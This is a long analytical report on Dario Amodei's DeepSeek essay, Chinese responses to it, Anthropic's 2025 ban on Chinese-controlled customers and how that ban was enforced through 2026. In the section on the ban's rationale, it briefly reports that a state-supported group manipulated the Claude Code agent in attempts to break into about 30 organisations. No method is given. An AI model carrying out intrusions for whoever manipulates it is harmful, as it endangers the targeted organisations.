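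Amodei credits DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" in V3, mainly in engineering. He is less impressed by R1, which DeepSeek made by adding a second stage of training. This stage, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for correctly solving problems with checkable answers. Amodei writes that R1 "essentially replicates" o1 and was probably very cheap to make once V3 existed. Companies had only just begun to spend money on the second stage, so several could make good reasoning models for the time being. He expected that to end quickly once the stage cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

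### Fifty thousand chips and two possible worlds

The $6 million covered one training run, but a laboratory also needs chips for experiments and failed attempts. Amodei cites a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and adds that "we can't be certain it is true". He guesses that the major American AI companies had two or three times as many. If these figures are right, DeepSeek was a well-funded company with good engineers, and its success did not show that a laboratory could do without chips.

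The Hopper family of chips includes the H800 and the H20, both of which DeepSeek probably obtained legally. The US government had banned sales of the family's standard chip, the H100, to China since its release, so any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. A week later, Amodei told ChinaTalk that the reported number of H100s was about 10,000, and acknowledged that a Chinese shell company might have used them in a third country. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the export controls.

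Amodei expects that building AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He expects American companies to have the chips, so he thinks the outcome depends on whether China gets them too. He argues that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion, and that a million chips are physically hard to move. Export controls might therefore keep millions of chips out of China even though they failed to stop tens of thousands.

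If China gets the chips, Amodei foresees a "bipolar" world in which both countries have extremely capable AI. He doubts the balance would hold, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base, so it might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China does not get the chips, he expects a "unipolar" world, at least for a while. A temporary American lead might then become a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. In a footnote, he adds that China should still share in AI's benefits for science and medicine, and that the aim is to prevent military dominance.

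A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost at once, so a shortage of chips would not leave the United States alone with them. As a partial answer, the commenter added that a thief might lack the computing power to run the models at a competitive scale. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that stopping a state from stealing models for two years would be "quite challenging". He also told Schneider that two years was the largest lead he thought feasible, which fits poorly with the "long-lasting" lead he hoped for in the essay.

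### Did he contradict himself about smuggled chips?

The most detailed attack from China is GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, the English version of a long Chinese commentary. Its author was shocked that Amodei would openly use a word like "unipolar", and reported that many Chinese AI practitioners had lost their basic respect for him overnight. The commentary mainly accuses Amodei of relying on the claim that DeepSeek smuggled chips to deny that V3 was cheap, then forgetting the smuggling when he says the export controls have not failed.

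Most of this commentary misreads the essay. Amodei accepts the $6 million figure "at face value" and disputes only the comparison with the billions that American companies spend on everything they do. He uses the 50,000 chips to estimate DeepSeek's total budget, and the estimate doesn't depend on whether DeepSeek bought them legally. The commentary describes all 50,000 as smuggled and includes A100s, an older chip that isn't in Amodei's list. If the 10,000 H100s he mentioned to ChinaTalk are the only illegal ones, the other 40,000 chips were legal when Nvidia shipped them.

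Amodei also discusses smuggling at length in the section on export controls, where he argues that the controls were not designed to stop purchases of this size. Controls can miss small purchases and still block much larger ones.

But part of the charge is fair, because Amodei's answers to two objections are in tension. He rejects the claim that the controls forced DeepSeek to become efficient, saying the company was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American laboratories. He also rejects the claim that the controls failed, saying they are "actually working and adapting", since without them all its chips would have been H100s. If both are true, the controls left DeepSeek with worse chips but did not hold it back much. Singer and Sheehan's later judgment that the early effect was modest supports this reading. Amodei had a reasonable argument that tighter controls would matter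 once models needed millions of chips, but little evidence that the existing ones had slowed DeepSeek by January 2025.

The argument is also hard to refute with the evidence of the time. Amodei could have credited the controls if DeepSeek had failed, and he could point to the chips they had not stopped when it succeeded. He does make one testable prediction in his footnotes, that export controls would greatly widen the gap in chips between DeepSeek and American companies in the next generation of data centres.

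The commentary's author also sees a second contradiction, that Amodei plays down DeepSeek while demanding that America hold China back. Amodei avoids this contradiction by distinguishing DeepSeek's existing models from what a Chinese company might build with millions of chips. The author also complains that Amodei would not admit that everyone was cutting costs and a Chinese company happened to do it first. Amodei writes almost exactly that, and adds that a Chinese company being first "has never happened before and is geopolitically significant".

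The author has a better case on R1, because Amodei does not mention R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Some researchers thought R1-Zero was the more important result. Another commenter on LessWrong noticed the omission and wondered whether the big laboratories already knew the method or Amodei was deliberately underplaying it.

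### The charge of commercial fear

The commentary attributes all this to Anthropic's fear of DeepSeek. In January 2025 Anthropic sold no reasoning model, and its prices were among the highest in the industry, while DeepSeek's were among the lowest. Amodei had also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments to guide training, and R1 suggested that a model could learn to reason without such feedback. The author infers that Anthropic was about to release a general model with built-in reasoning, and that Amodei wanted to lower people's opinion of R1 first.

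The author's inference about the product was good. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, less than four weeks after the essay, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists it as a reasoning model. Amodei had a commercial reason to want R1 to look ordinary.

A fuller version of the commentary, Coinlive's *Why Anthropic CEO is hostile to DeepSeek and Chinese AI*, adds a political motive. The author argues that "safety" is Anthropic's selling point and that the US government is the buyer that cares most about it. The White House had just backed Stargate, a huge data-centre project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, in which Anthropic had no part. On this reading, Anthropic used the article with Pottinger to approach the new administration, and had to take a hard line on China to be accepted.

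The dates undercut the claim that R1 caused Amodei's position. He had proposed blocking adversaries' access to chips in October 2024, and his article with Pottinger came out two weeks before R1. The commentary's author admits that Amodei had "always been like this", so competition with DeepSeek can explain at most the timing and the tone. The commentary opens by accusing Amodei of hypocrisy for publishing a generous vision of AI and then, a few months later, a plan to hold China back. But "Machines of Loving Grace", which set out that vision, already contained the plan. Someone who knew only its passages on medicine and poverty would naturally have felt misled.

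The government-contract theory fits Amodei's behaviour even less well. By the commentary's own account, he mocked Stargate as "a mess" and was almost alone among AI founders in supporting a California safety bill that most of Silicon Valley opposed. A year later he publicly attacked the Trump administration's decision on H200 sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). An executive whose main aim was federal contracts would probably have kept quiet about these issues.

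Suspicion of Amodei's motives was not limited to China. After reading the essay, Marcus wrote that DeepSeek "definitely has him rattled" and that the controls he wanted would help his company. In June 2026 the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily was still making this argument, in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). The controls would help Anthropic, but they could still be good policy. To show otherwise, a critic has to address what Amodei thinks the Chinese government would do with powerful AI, which is his reason for wanting the controls, and the commentary does not. It ends by claiming that American founders submit to nationalism, while Chinese founders such as DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng have learned to be cosmopolitan. Amodei had already granted that DeepSeek's staff seemed to be "smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology".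 He objects that they answer to an authoritarian government whatever they want, and defending Liang's outlook does not rebut that objection.

### The engineer's answer: AI will spread anyway

An engineer wrote a calmer rebuttal, which readers widely shared and praised. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translates it in full and includes remarks from WeChat groups of Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors. The engineer agrees with much of Amodei's technical account, arguing that DeepSeek's success was not a miracle and that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached the same level in 2024 or 2025. In the engineer's view, DeepSeek got there by pushing known techniques to their limit, without new mathematics or a new kind of AI.

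They disagree about what follows. The engineer thinks that a country can block nuclear weapons but not AI, which is more like energy, semiconductors or cloud computing, industries that many countries eventually build. Researchers everywhere draw on the same published papers and open code. The engineer expects export controls to make high-end chips harder to get and says they may delay some Chinese breakthroughs, but that capital markets, supply chains and China's own hardware will provide ways round them in the long run. "The U.S. won't monopolize AI. China won't be blocked," the engineer concludes, adding that Europe, Japan and India will have their share too.

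Amodei could accept nearly all of this. He too expects China to catch up in chipmaking eventually, and the engineer accepts that controls cause delays in the short term. They disagree about how much a delay matters. If AI develops like electricity, a country that gets it two years late loses two years of growth and little else. If AI can speed up its own development and decide wars, a two-year lead might be decisive. The engineer assumes the first and Amodei the second, and neither gives much of an argument. Amodei claims only "at least the possibility" that a short lead becomes durable, which is modest support for a policy aimed at a sixth of humanity. The engineer restates Amodei's view of that possibility but does not discuss it further.

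Others in the WeChat groups commented more on Amodei himself than on his forecast. Geopolitechs reports that many thought he was partly right but had left out inconvenient facts, and found the essay "a bit small-minded". One person compared him to someone who blows out another's candle in the hope that his own will shine brighter. An engineer grouped him with Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang as American executives who had given up the pure pursuit of AI to take political sides. One member chose these remarks from a few private groups, so we can't infer from them what Chinese engineers in general thought. Still, some people in the industry could accept Amodei's analysis and be disappointed in him, a combination missing from the official replies of 2026.

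The candle metaphor misses Amodei's stated aim, which is to limit China's AI because of the harm China might do with it. He writes that export controls are "not a way to duck the competition" and that American companies must still build better models.

### How far behind Chinese models were in 2026

The engineer's forecast can be compared with nearly two years of results. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of ability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model that led this index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek's V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but was about eight months behind the leading American models.

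Other sources describe near equality. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's annual AI Index, which put the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%.

A model can trail by a small percentage and still be many months behind, because test scores rise slowly at the top. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, a difference of about 5%. Yet V3.2 also scored slightly below OpenAI's o3, which had come out eight months earlier. Percentages make the race look closer, but months are the better measure for Amodei's argument, because he sees a lead as a way to gain time.

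The gap seemed to close in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of chatbots and cost 40% less. Moonshot compared it to Anthropic's newer Claude Fable. But in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government agencies found K3 "significantly below" the latest leading models in early tests of hacking ability, the area with the clearest military use. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one, meaning one that anyone can download and run.

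The engineer was right that the controls would not shut China out. Moonshot published K3's weights, so people in any country can now run a model not far behind the best, which also supports the claim about diffusion. The forecast was less accurate about who would build such models. Epoch AI lists Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, at 134.9, below DeepSeek's R1 from January, so Europe at least was far behind in building the best models.

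The engineer was perhaps too confident about hardware. In November, nearly two years after the rebuttal, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, one of China's best laboratories, relied on computing power outside China. The company expected that losing this access entirely would increase the time between its major releases from six months to 12 or more. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

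None of this vindicates Amodei either. A lag of four to nine months is well short of the two years he hoped for, and the world of 2026 is neither unipolar nor evenly bipolar. He can fairly reply that Washington never gave his policy a proper trial, since it loosened the chip controls in the winter of 2025–26, and that some Chinese models may owe part of their quality to distillation from American ones. The engineer can respond that governments always loosen such controls eventually because companies want to sell, which is one reason the controls can't work.

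### The ChinaTalk interview in Chinese

Amodei's interview with Schneider came out on 5 February 2025, a week after the essay, and gave Chinese readers more to object to. Near the end, Schneider asked what Amodei would say to Chinese citizens studying in the West who wondered why they should work for him. Amodei replied that he had "no beef" with talented researchers anywhere and that his concern was with authoritarian government. He said his view "would be completely different" if China had become more liberal over the previous 10 or 15 years. He added, "This is not about animus against a country." Schneider joked that the interview would now certainly not go viral in China.

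ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* reports that full translations circulated on WeChat, including Amodei's views on export controls and strategic competition. One translation containing the remark about China's government disappeared, and nobody has established whether WeChat, the regulator or the account's owner removed it. Other translations with the same passage stayed up on WeChat and elsewhere, as did a subtitled copy of the video on Bilibili.

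Chinese readers could therefore see Amodei's distinction between a government and a country, which Wallstreetcn's readers were not shown a year later. It is unclear whether the distinction made any impression, since none of the passages ChinaTalk quotes from five Chinese commentators mentions it. Perhaps the writers found it unconvincing, or perhaps they saw no safe way to discuss whether their government deserved Amodei's distrust. Agreeing with him would be dangerous and arguing the point at length would mean repeating the accusation, so it was easier to treat him as hostile to China.

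Judging by the interview, the distinction seems sincere, because Amodei names the change that would make him drop the policy. But it offers little comfort to a Chinese engineer, since export controls apply to everyone in the country, including people who had no say in its form of government.

#### Safety as a shield

Amodei also said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests of whether models would give out information about biological weapons. He said it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against providing material that a user couldn't easily find on Google or in textbooks, but he gave no figures. He added that existing models were not yet dangerous in this way, and advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously before they became so.

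The WeChat account AI趋势全天候 accepted that AI safety matters but warned of people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another account, 子川投资笔记, used the interview to argue something similar. By its summary, Amodei thinks containing China matters more than safety, sees no option but to accelerate, and wants any dialogue between the two countries to take place on Western terms.

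The summary's first two points are wrong. Amodei favours export controls because they would let America stay ahead without accelerating as much, and he wants to use part of the lead to work on safety. The third point is more accurate. He told ChinaTalk that the world would eventually need international rules for AI, and that he hoped the United States would lead in setting them up "from a place of strength". He doubted that talks would achieve much in the meantime, partly because he had heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when an American delegation raised AI safety. The summary is also fair in saying that his argument shifts some of the responsibility for AI's dangers onto China, because he presents Chinese competition as the reason America can't simply slow down.

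Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a democratic lead in AI: authoritarian governments would use powerful AI badly, and a close race would leave no time for safety. Only the second concerns technical safety, so he would still want China behind even if AI turned out to be perfectly controllable. Critics are right that safety doesn't explain the whole policy, but it wasn't a pretext, because he had publicly stated the other reason in an essay, a newspaper article and an interview. The technology outlet 智东西 called his views rather extreme and observed that he had "openly exposed the underlying logic" of American measures against China.

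Several commentators presented it as their own discovery that the controls were a way to buy time, although Amodei says this himself. They expected the effort to fail as more Chinese companies emerged, and some took his concern as a compliment, reasoning that nobody bothers to restrain a weak competitor. The Weibo blogger 宝玉xp highlighted his admission that DeepSeek might now belong with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies able to train leading models, and noted that users on X thought he was accidentally advertising DeepSeek.

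#### An invitation to Chinese engineers

Asked for a message to DeepSeek, Amodei said his "number one hope" was for its engineers to come to work in the United States, at Anthropic or another company. If they would not, he hoped they would take AI's risks seriously. The WeChat account 风投十年 saw an astonishing double standard in this. It paraphrased him as telling Chinese researchers that they had no future in advanced AI at home and might as well move to America, since they couldn't get the best chips anyway.

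Amodei did not say that Chinese engineers had no future in China, and he had just called DeepSeek a serious new competitor. If his quarrel is with a government, he can consistently welcome people who live under it. But every engineer who accepted his invitation would strengthen an American laboratory and weaken a Chinese one, so the invitation would serve the same lead as the chip controls. ChinaTalk found other commentators who saw it as an attempt to drain China's talent, and they were right about the effect.

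Amodei also made a proposal in the interview that drew less comment. Schneider asked how someone who wanted AI to benefit everyone could want to hold back a country with one-sixth of the world's people. Amodei answered that American companies could keep their models in the United States and rent out access, so that Chinese users could develop cancer drugs or cleaner energy while the provider blocked work on weapons. He called this "a useful form of trade" and said it should happen. Seven months later, Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world.

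## Anthropic's 2025 ban on Chinese-controlled customers

On 4 September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would stop serving companies under Chinese control, including those that operate entirely outside China. Most of Amodei's earlier proposals had been for governments to carry out, but Anthropic could take this step itself, and it gave up revenue to do so. The Chinese foreign ministry barely reacted, Chinese competitors courted Anthropic's customers, and many Chinese programmers kept using Claude while complaining about Anthropic.

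### Ownership as well as location

Anthropic has never offered Claude in mainland China. It opened the service to the public in July 2023 in the United States and Britain only, and left out the mainland as it added other countries, as 袁 recounts in *Claude封号简史* (2026), a history of Claude account closures published on the Chinese business site Huxiu. These limits were based on location, so a company in Shenzhen that could not buy access itself could do so through a subsidiary in Singapore.

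Anthropic closed this gap in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It now refuses to serve companies controlled through ownership from places where Claude is unavailable, "regardless of where they operate". That includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. The restrictions also cover Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, but China is the only restricted country the announcement names.

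Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a software firm whose offices, staff and customers are all in Singapore, and local investors own the rest. The firm could buy Claude under the old limits but can't under the new rule, because the Shenzhen company owns more than 50% of it. Holding the shares through a Cayman Islands company would not help, since indirect ownership counts. If the Shenzhen company cut its stake to 45%, the firm would pass the 50% test. Anthropic could still refuse it if that stake gave the Shenzhen company control, because the 50% test is only one case of a wider rule about control. The test counts shares held by companies, so it does not obviously cover a Singapore start-up whose Chinese founders own it personally.

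Large Chinese groups have subsidiaries of this kind. The technology site The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect.

Anthropic's main reason for the ban is that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want. A subsidiary abroad might therefore use Claude to build tools for the Chinese military. Amodei had also distinguished DeepSeek's staff from their government in this way.

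Anthropic adds that such companies might use Claude to improve their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. Preventing this protects American firms more obviously than it protects safety, and critics could quote the sentence as evidence of a commercial motive. Amodei's argument links the two aims, because democracies can only lead in AI if their companies do.

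There is some evidence for the military concern. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that many Chinese companies were helping the army adopt AI, in work ranging from underwater drones to combat decisions. Anthropic also says, in its October 2026 prospectus for a public share sale, that it established in September 2025, the month of the ban, that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) stresses that this attribution is Anthropic's own. Even if it is right, asking customers about their shareholders would not stop hackers who hide their identity.

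The rule is also blunt, because it treats a Chinese-owned games studio like an arms supplier. In February Amodei had suggested renting access to Chinese users while blocking work on weapons. Anthropic did not explain why it now restricted customers by ownership rather than use. It may have decided it could not tell how customers would later use Claude's work. If so, the trade Amodei had called useful was never very practical.

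The wording also caused offence. Anthropic gave China as an example of "adversarial nations", and the Chinese researcher Yao Shunyu left the company partly over such language. Anthropic also said that the "safety and security" of AI, both translated as *anquan* in Chinese, depend on preventing its misuse by authoritarian adversaries.

### What the rule cost Anthropic

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce the company's revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", Semafor reported. *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reports that the rule took effect immediately and that Anthropic understood some of the business would go to rivals. The company could afford the loss, having announced that week that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The loss is still some evidence that Anthropic meant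 what it said, because it gave up paying customers that its competitors could keep.

Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China, told the news agency AFP that no major American AI company had imposed such a formal, public ban before. He expected people to ask whether other companies should do the same. In July 2026, Anthropic described itself as the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries abroad, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal.

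### A short official reply and a longer column

An AFP reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the ban the next day. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said he was "not familiar with the specifics", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 5, 2025* (2025). He added that Beijing objects to "politicizing trade and sci-tech issues" or turning them into weapons, which he said helps nobody. He did not mention Anthropic by name or respond to its statements about Chinese companies.

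Anthropic's terms of service were evidently a small matter to the ministry compared with other topics at the briefing. Guo also said that he was not familiar with the specifics of a possible Mexican tariff on Chinese goods, but he answered that question at greater length. He told the Philippines that it would "pay the price" for letting a Taiwanese official visit.

State television was restrained too. *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* (2025), by the state broadcaster's international arm, CGTN, is a neutral report based partly on AFP's. It explains the 50% test and quotes Cook. A similar article from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ quotes Anthropic's warning about "adversarial military and intelligence services", which CGTN's version omits. CGTN's version ends instead with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay authors who accused it of pirating their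 books. The omission resembles the cuts that Wallstreetcn made to Amodei's essay four months later, but CGTN's editors may not have removed anything, because AFP may have issued more than one version of its report.

The fullest reply in state media was *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry* (Liang and Hu, 2025), published in Science and Technology Daily on 13 September. It appeared in "Clear Voice", a new English-language column meant to correct what the newspaper considers misconceptions about scientific cooperation. Liang and Hu present the ban as part of an escalating American campaign against Chinese technology, and leave open whether Anthropic acted on its own initiative or because of political forces. They argue that the campaign won't work on AI because Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are flourishing, and because forward-thinking Chinese companies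 believe in self-reliance and would not stake their future on American models anyway. American companies increasingly keep their models closed, which Liang and Hu say slows innovation, while Chinese companies publish theirs. They conclude that Anthropic has hurt itself by losing money and the experience of serving one of the world's largest AI markets.

Much of Liang and Hu's evidence is weak. To show that the ban was good news for Chinese AI, they cite comments under a Reddit post. One commenter called the ban a "nothingburger" and compared it to the chip sanctions, which the commenter thought had only spurred China to innovate. Such guesses provide almost no evidence about the Chinese industry. Liang and Hu also quote an Nvidia spokesperson who told American firms to innovate and not "tell tall tales". The spokesperson said this five months before the ban, in response to Anthropic's claims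 about chip smuggling, and Nvidia earns money from the chip sales to China that Anthropic wants to stop.

The column's most concrete evidence is a July ranking by LMArena, a testing platform created by University of California researchers. It put Chinese open models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba above similar products from Google and Meta. But the customers Anthropic turned away were losing Claude, which the column does not compare with any Chinese model.

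Liang and Hu's account of what Anthropic loses also fits poorly with their account of Chinese self-reliance. If the best Chinese companies don't depend on American AI, Anthropic gives up little experience by refusing them. They describe Anthropic as "voluntarily withdrawing" from the Chinese market, although they acknowledge that it had already barred users inside China. Their headline calls the ban a failure nine days after it began, when nobody could have known whether it had failed. They call Anthropic's accusation about military and intelligence work false without discussing the basis of its case, which is that the Chinese government can compel companies to help with such work.

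Their confidence in open models has held up better, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed ten months later.

The column ends by warning technology companies not to become pawns in the "politicization, instrumentalization, and weaponization" of technology. RTÉ's translation of the end of Guo's answer uses the same three nouns, so the column evidently took its closing line from the ministry, though it added the argument that Guo had left out.

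### Offers to displaced customers

Zhipu, a Beijing laboratory that calls itself Z.ai abroad, responded within a day. In a WeChat post on 5 September, it offered to help Claude's users switch to its GLM-4.5 model (Telecomlive, *China’s AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate*, 2025). The offer was for customers who use Claude through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Zhipu had built its own API to accept requests in Anthropic's format, so customers could redirect existing software to GLM by changing a web address.

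The offer was still open in 2026. In its instructions, 智谱 (Zhipu) tells developers to change the address, access key and model name, and promises that they will have nothing new to learn. It also invites them to run Claude Code with a Zhipu model. Zhipu was in effect conceding that programmers liked Anthropic's tool, and offering to replace only the model, which Anthropic would not sell them.

Zhipu had done this the year before, when OpenAI cut off API access from China. According to Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China*, Zhipu's "relocation plan" offered developers 150 million free tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use) and training in moving to GLM. Heavy users could get as many free tokens as they had been using at OpenAI, and help from consultants and engineers.

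Moonshot also pursued Claude's former customers, according to KrASIA's *Anthropic's China ban seen as low impact* (2025). KrASIA cites analysts who expected the ban to have little effect on AI development in mainland China, and notes that users there were still reaching Claude through unofficial channels. Cook also expected a modest commercial effect, but because he thought the Chinese groups concerned had already been choosing Chinese AI. In either case, few customers were looking for a new supplier. Events over the following year suggest that KrASIA's explanation was closer to the truth, at least for programmers.

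### Chinese programmers and Claude in 2026

In January 2026 Afra Wang, who writes the newsletter Concurrent, met a few dozen AI developers in Shanghai, Hangzhou and nearby Liangzhu. They all used Western coding tools rather than Chinese ones, and they mentioned Claude more than any other model. Wang acknowledged that her sample was probably biased. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, quotes her account in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026). In April the technology publication The Information reported that Anthropic had "quietly flourished in China" because both start-ups and big technology companies were getting around its restrictions.

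A Zhihu user called Morgan, whose answer drew 1,472 upvotes in a thread with 1.6 million views, summed up the big companies' attitude to using Claude as "secretly use it". Morgan wrote that managers talked about security and compliance but knowingly let programmers use Claude, and that some even reimbursed them. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu all had their own coding assistants, but Morgan said their programmers rarely used them.

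Claude's main attraction was its skill at programming and long autonomous tasks. 袁 writes that many Chinese developers find it irreplaceable for such work, and that this leaves Anthropic with an awkward choice, because the abilities the company tries hardest to protect are the ones that draw people to Claude.

The same article reports many complaints from users who like Claude but feel that Anthropic dislikes them. One user had taken precautions for more than a year, at first writing to Claude only in English, before Anthropic closed his account because its system classified him as under 18. He wrote that he could have accepted a ban for being Chinese, which would have been like dying of old age, but this was a sudden death. When Anthropic added a Chinese-language interface and began to list UnionPay, a Chinese payment network, as an option, some users joked that it was luring them in for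 slaughter. 袁 remarks that for ordinary users on the mainland, Anthropic's grand ideas about safety mean that they cannot buy Claude officially even when they are willing to pay.

Chinese readers are also curious about Amodei's time at Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley, where he worked in 2014 and helped build a system that recognised speech in English and Mandarin. He told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he had stayed only a year and that the experience was not the main source of his views on China.

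#### Tighter enforcement

Anthropic made the ban harder to evade during 2026. In April it began asking some customers for a government identity document and a photograph of themselves. That spring it also added unannounced code to Claude Code that could flag users in China or linked to a Chinese laboratory. Its discovery caused an uproar in July. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* reports that Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, called the code an experiment to stop account abuse and distillation, and said that stronger safeguards had since replaced it. Alibaba ordered its staff to stop using Claude Code.

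On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database, which China's industry ministry runs, warned that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 of Anthropic's Claude Code contained a "backdoor". It said the software might send users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent, according to All About Industries' *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*. Anthropic had raised a similar concern about Chinese companies ten months earlier, when it justified its ban by saying that they might have to hand over data.

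Opinions about the code differed by country. ChinAI found that users of a Claude forum on Reddit mostly thought it a "reasonable, if sneaky" way to catch resellers and stop distillation. On Zhihu, one user joked in a popular answer that Anthropic was the American company second most unfriendly to China, after TikTok. Another user, more seriously, recalled that Alibaba had once hidden a Christmas decoration in a software library used by other companies. Many users had called that a backdoor, and some big companies had made their staff switch to something else. The user thought it would be bizarre to forgive Anthropic for something worse. The comparison is fair, because although people who break a company's terms can expect it to look for them, programmers let Claude Code work on their own computers, and hidden code gives every customer a reason to trust Anthropic less.

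Official language also grew harsher that summer. On 30 August, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV set conditions for AI talks with Washington and accused Anthropic of bad behaviour, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). A year earlier, Guo had said he did not know the details of Anthropic's ban.

Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000. These totals, which 袁 takes from Anthropic's transparency report, cover the whole world and every kind of violation, so they do not show how many of the users were Chinese.

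The same caution applies to a figure in Anthropic's prospectus that Chinese media seized on. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). 袁 calculates that this is between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion, based on revenue of about $33 billion. He says Chinese users obviously contributed a good part of it, which is likely but unproven. Anthropic does concede in the prospectus that third parties have bypassed its controls and that its compliance measures have not always worked, as Zhou reports.

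Enforcement remained inconsistent in the autumn. An updated policy, effective 12 November, still bases access on users' location and company ownership, and does not exclude people solely for being Chinese citizens. Yet EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some people who had shown a Chinese passport lost their accounts while others kept theirs.

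### Did the ban help Chinese AI companies?

Liang and Hu predicted that the ban would benefit Chinese AI, and others have since made similar predictions. After the vulnerability warning, analysts expected developers to move faster to Chinese coding tools such as ByteDance's Trae and Alibaba's Qoder, according to The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door*. Morgan predicted that every mainstream Chinese technology company would ban Claude Code by the following Monday, but that did not happen. Ding points out that even the ministry's database gave users the option of upgrading to a clean version, which suggests that the ministry did not expect all of them to give up the tool.

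Few measurements exist, and none isolates the effect of Anthropic's rule. Wang's conversations count against the claim, since four months after the ban she could not find a developer who used a Chinese coding tool. A report by the market research firm IDC seems to support it, giving Qoder 47.6% of the Chinese market for AI coding tools. Ding suspects that IDC surveyed companies, which would report the tool they had officially adopted even if their programmers were using Claude. A commenter on his newsletter had asked Alibaba employees, who said Claude was better than what they got in Qoder. A single market share figure also cannot show growth or its cause.

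Customers who lose access to Claude may not choose a Chinese replacement. The co-founder of a Beijing start-up told The Information that his access to Claude Code had stopped in April, soon after Anthropic announced the identity checks. He switched to OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI also bars customers in China but did not ask for identity documents.

The clearest rise in the use of Chinese models came after a different event. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to them for all customers until the government lifted the order. Fortune (2026) predicted that this might give open models, including Chinese ones, a big boost. By August, KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* had provided evidence of one, though it also mentions the rising cost of American models as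 a reason to look for alternatives. These were American companies reacting to their own government, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what Chinese-controlled companies did after September 2025.

The ban may even have been bad for Chinese companies in one respect. If a 2026 LessWrong post, *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, is right, Zhipu was competing with discounted Claude in the market Anthropic had tried to leave. In the post, a developer who could not legitimately get Claude describes resellers offering it at a steep discount. The developer argues that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 struggles to compete with a stronger American model at those prices, even though GLM is still cheaper. The developer admits to being frustrated with Anthropic, and the prices come from one part of an unofficial market.

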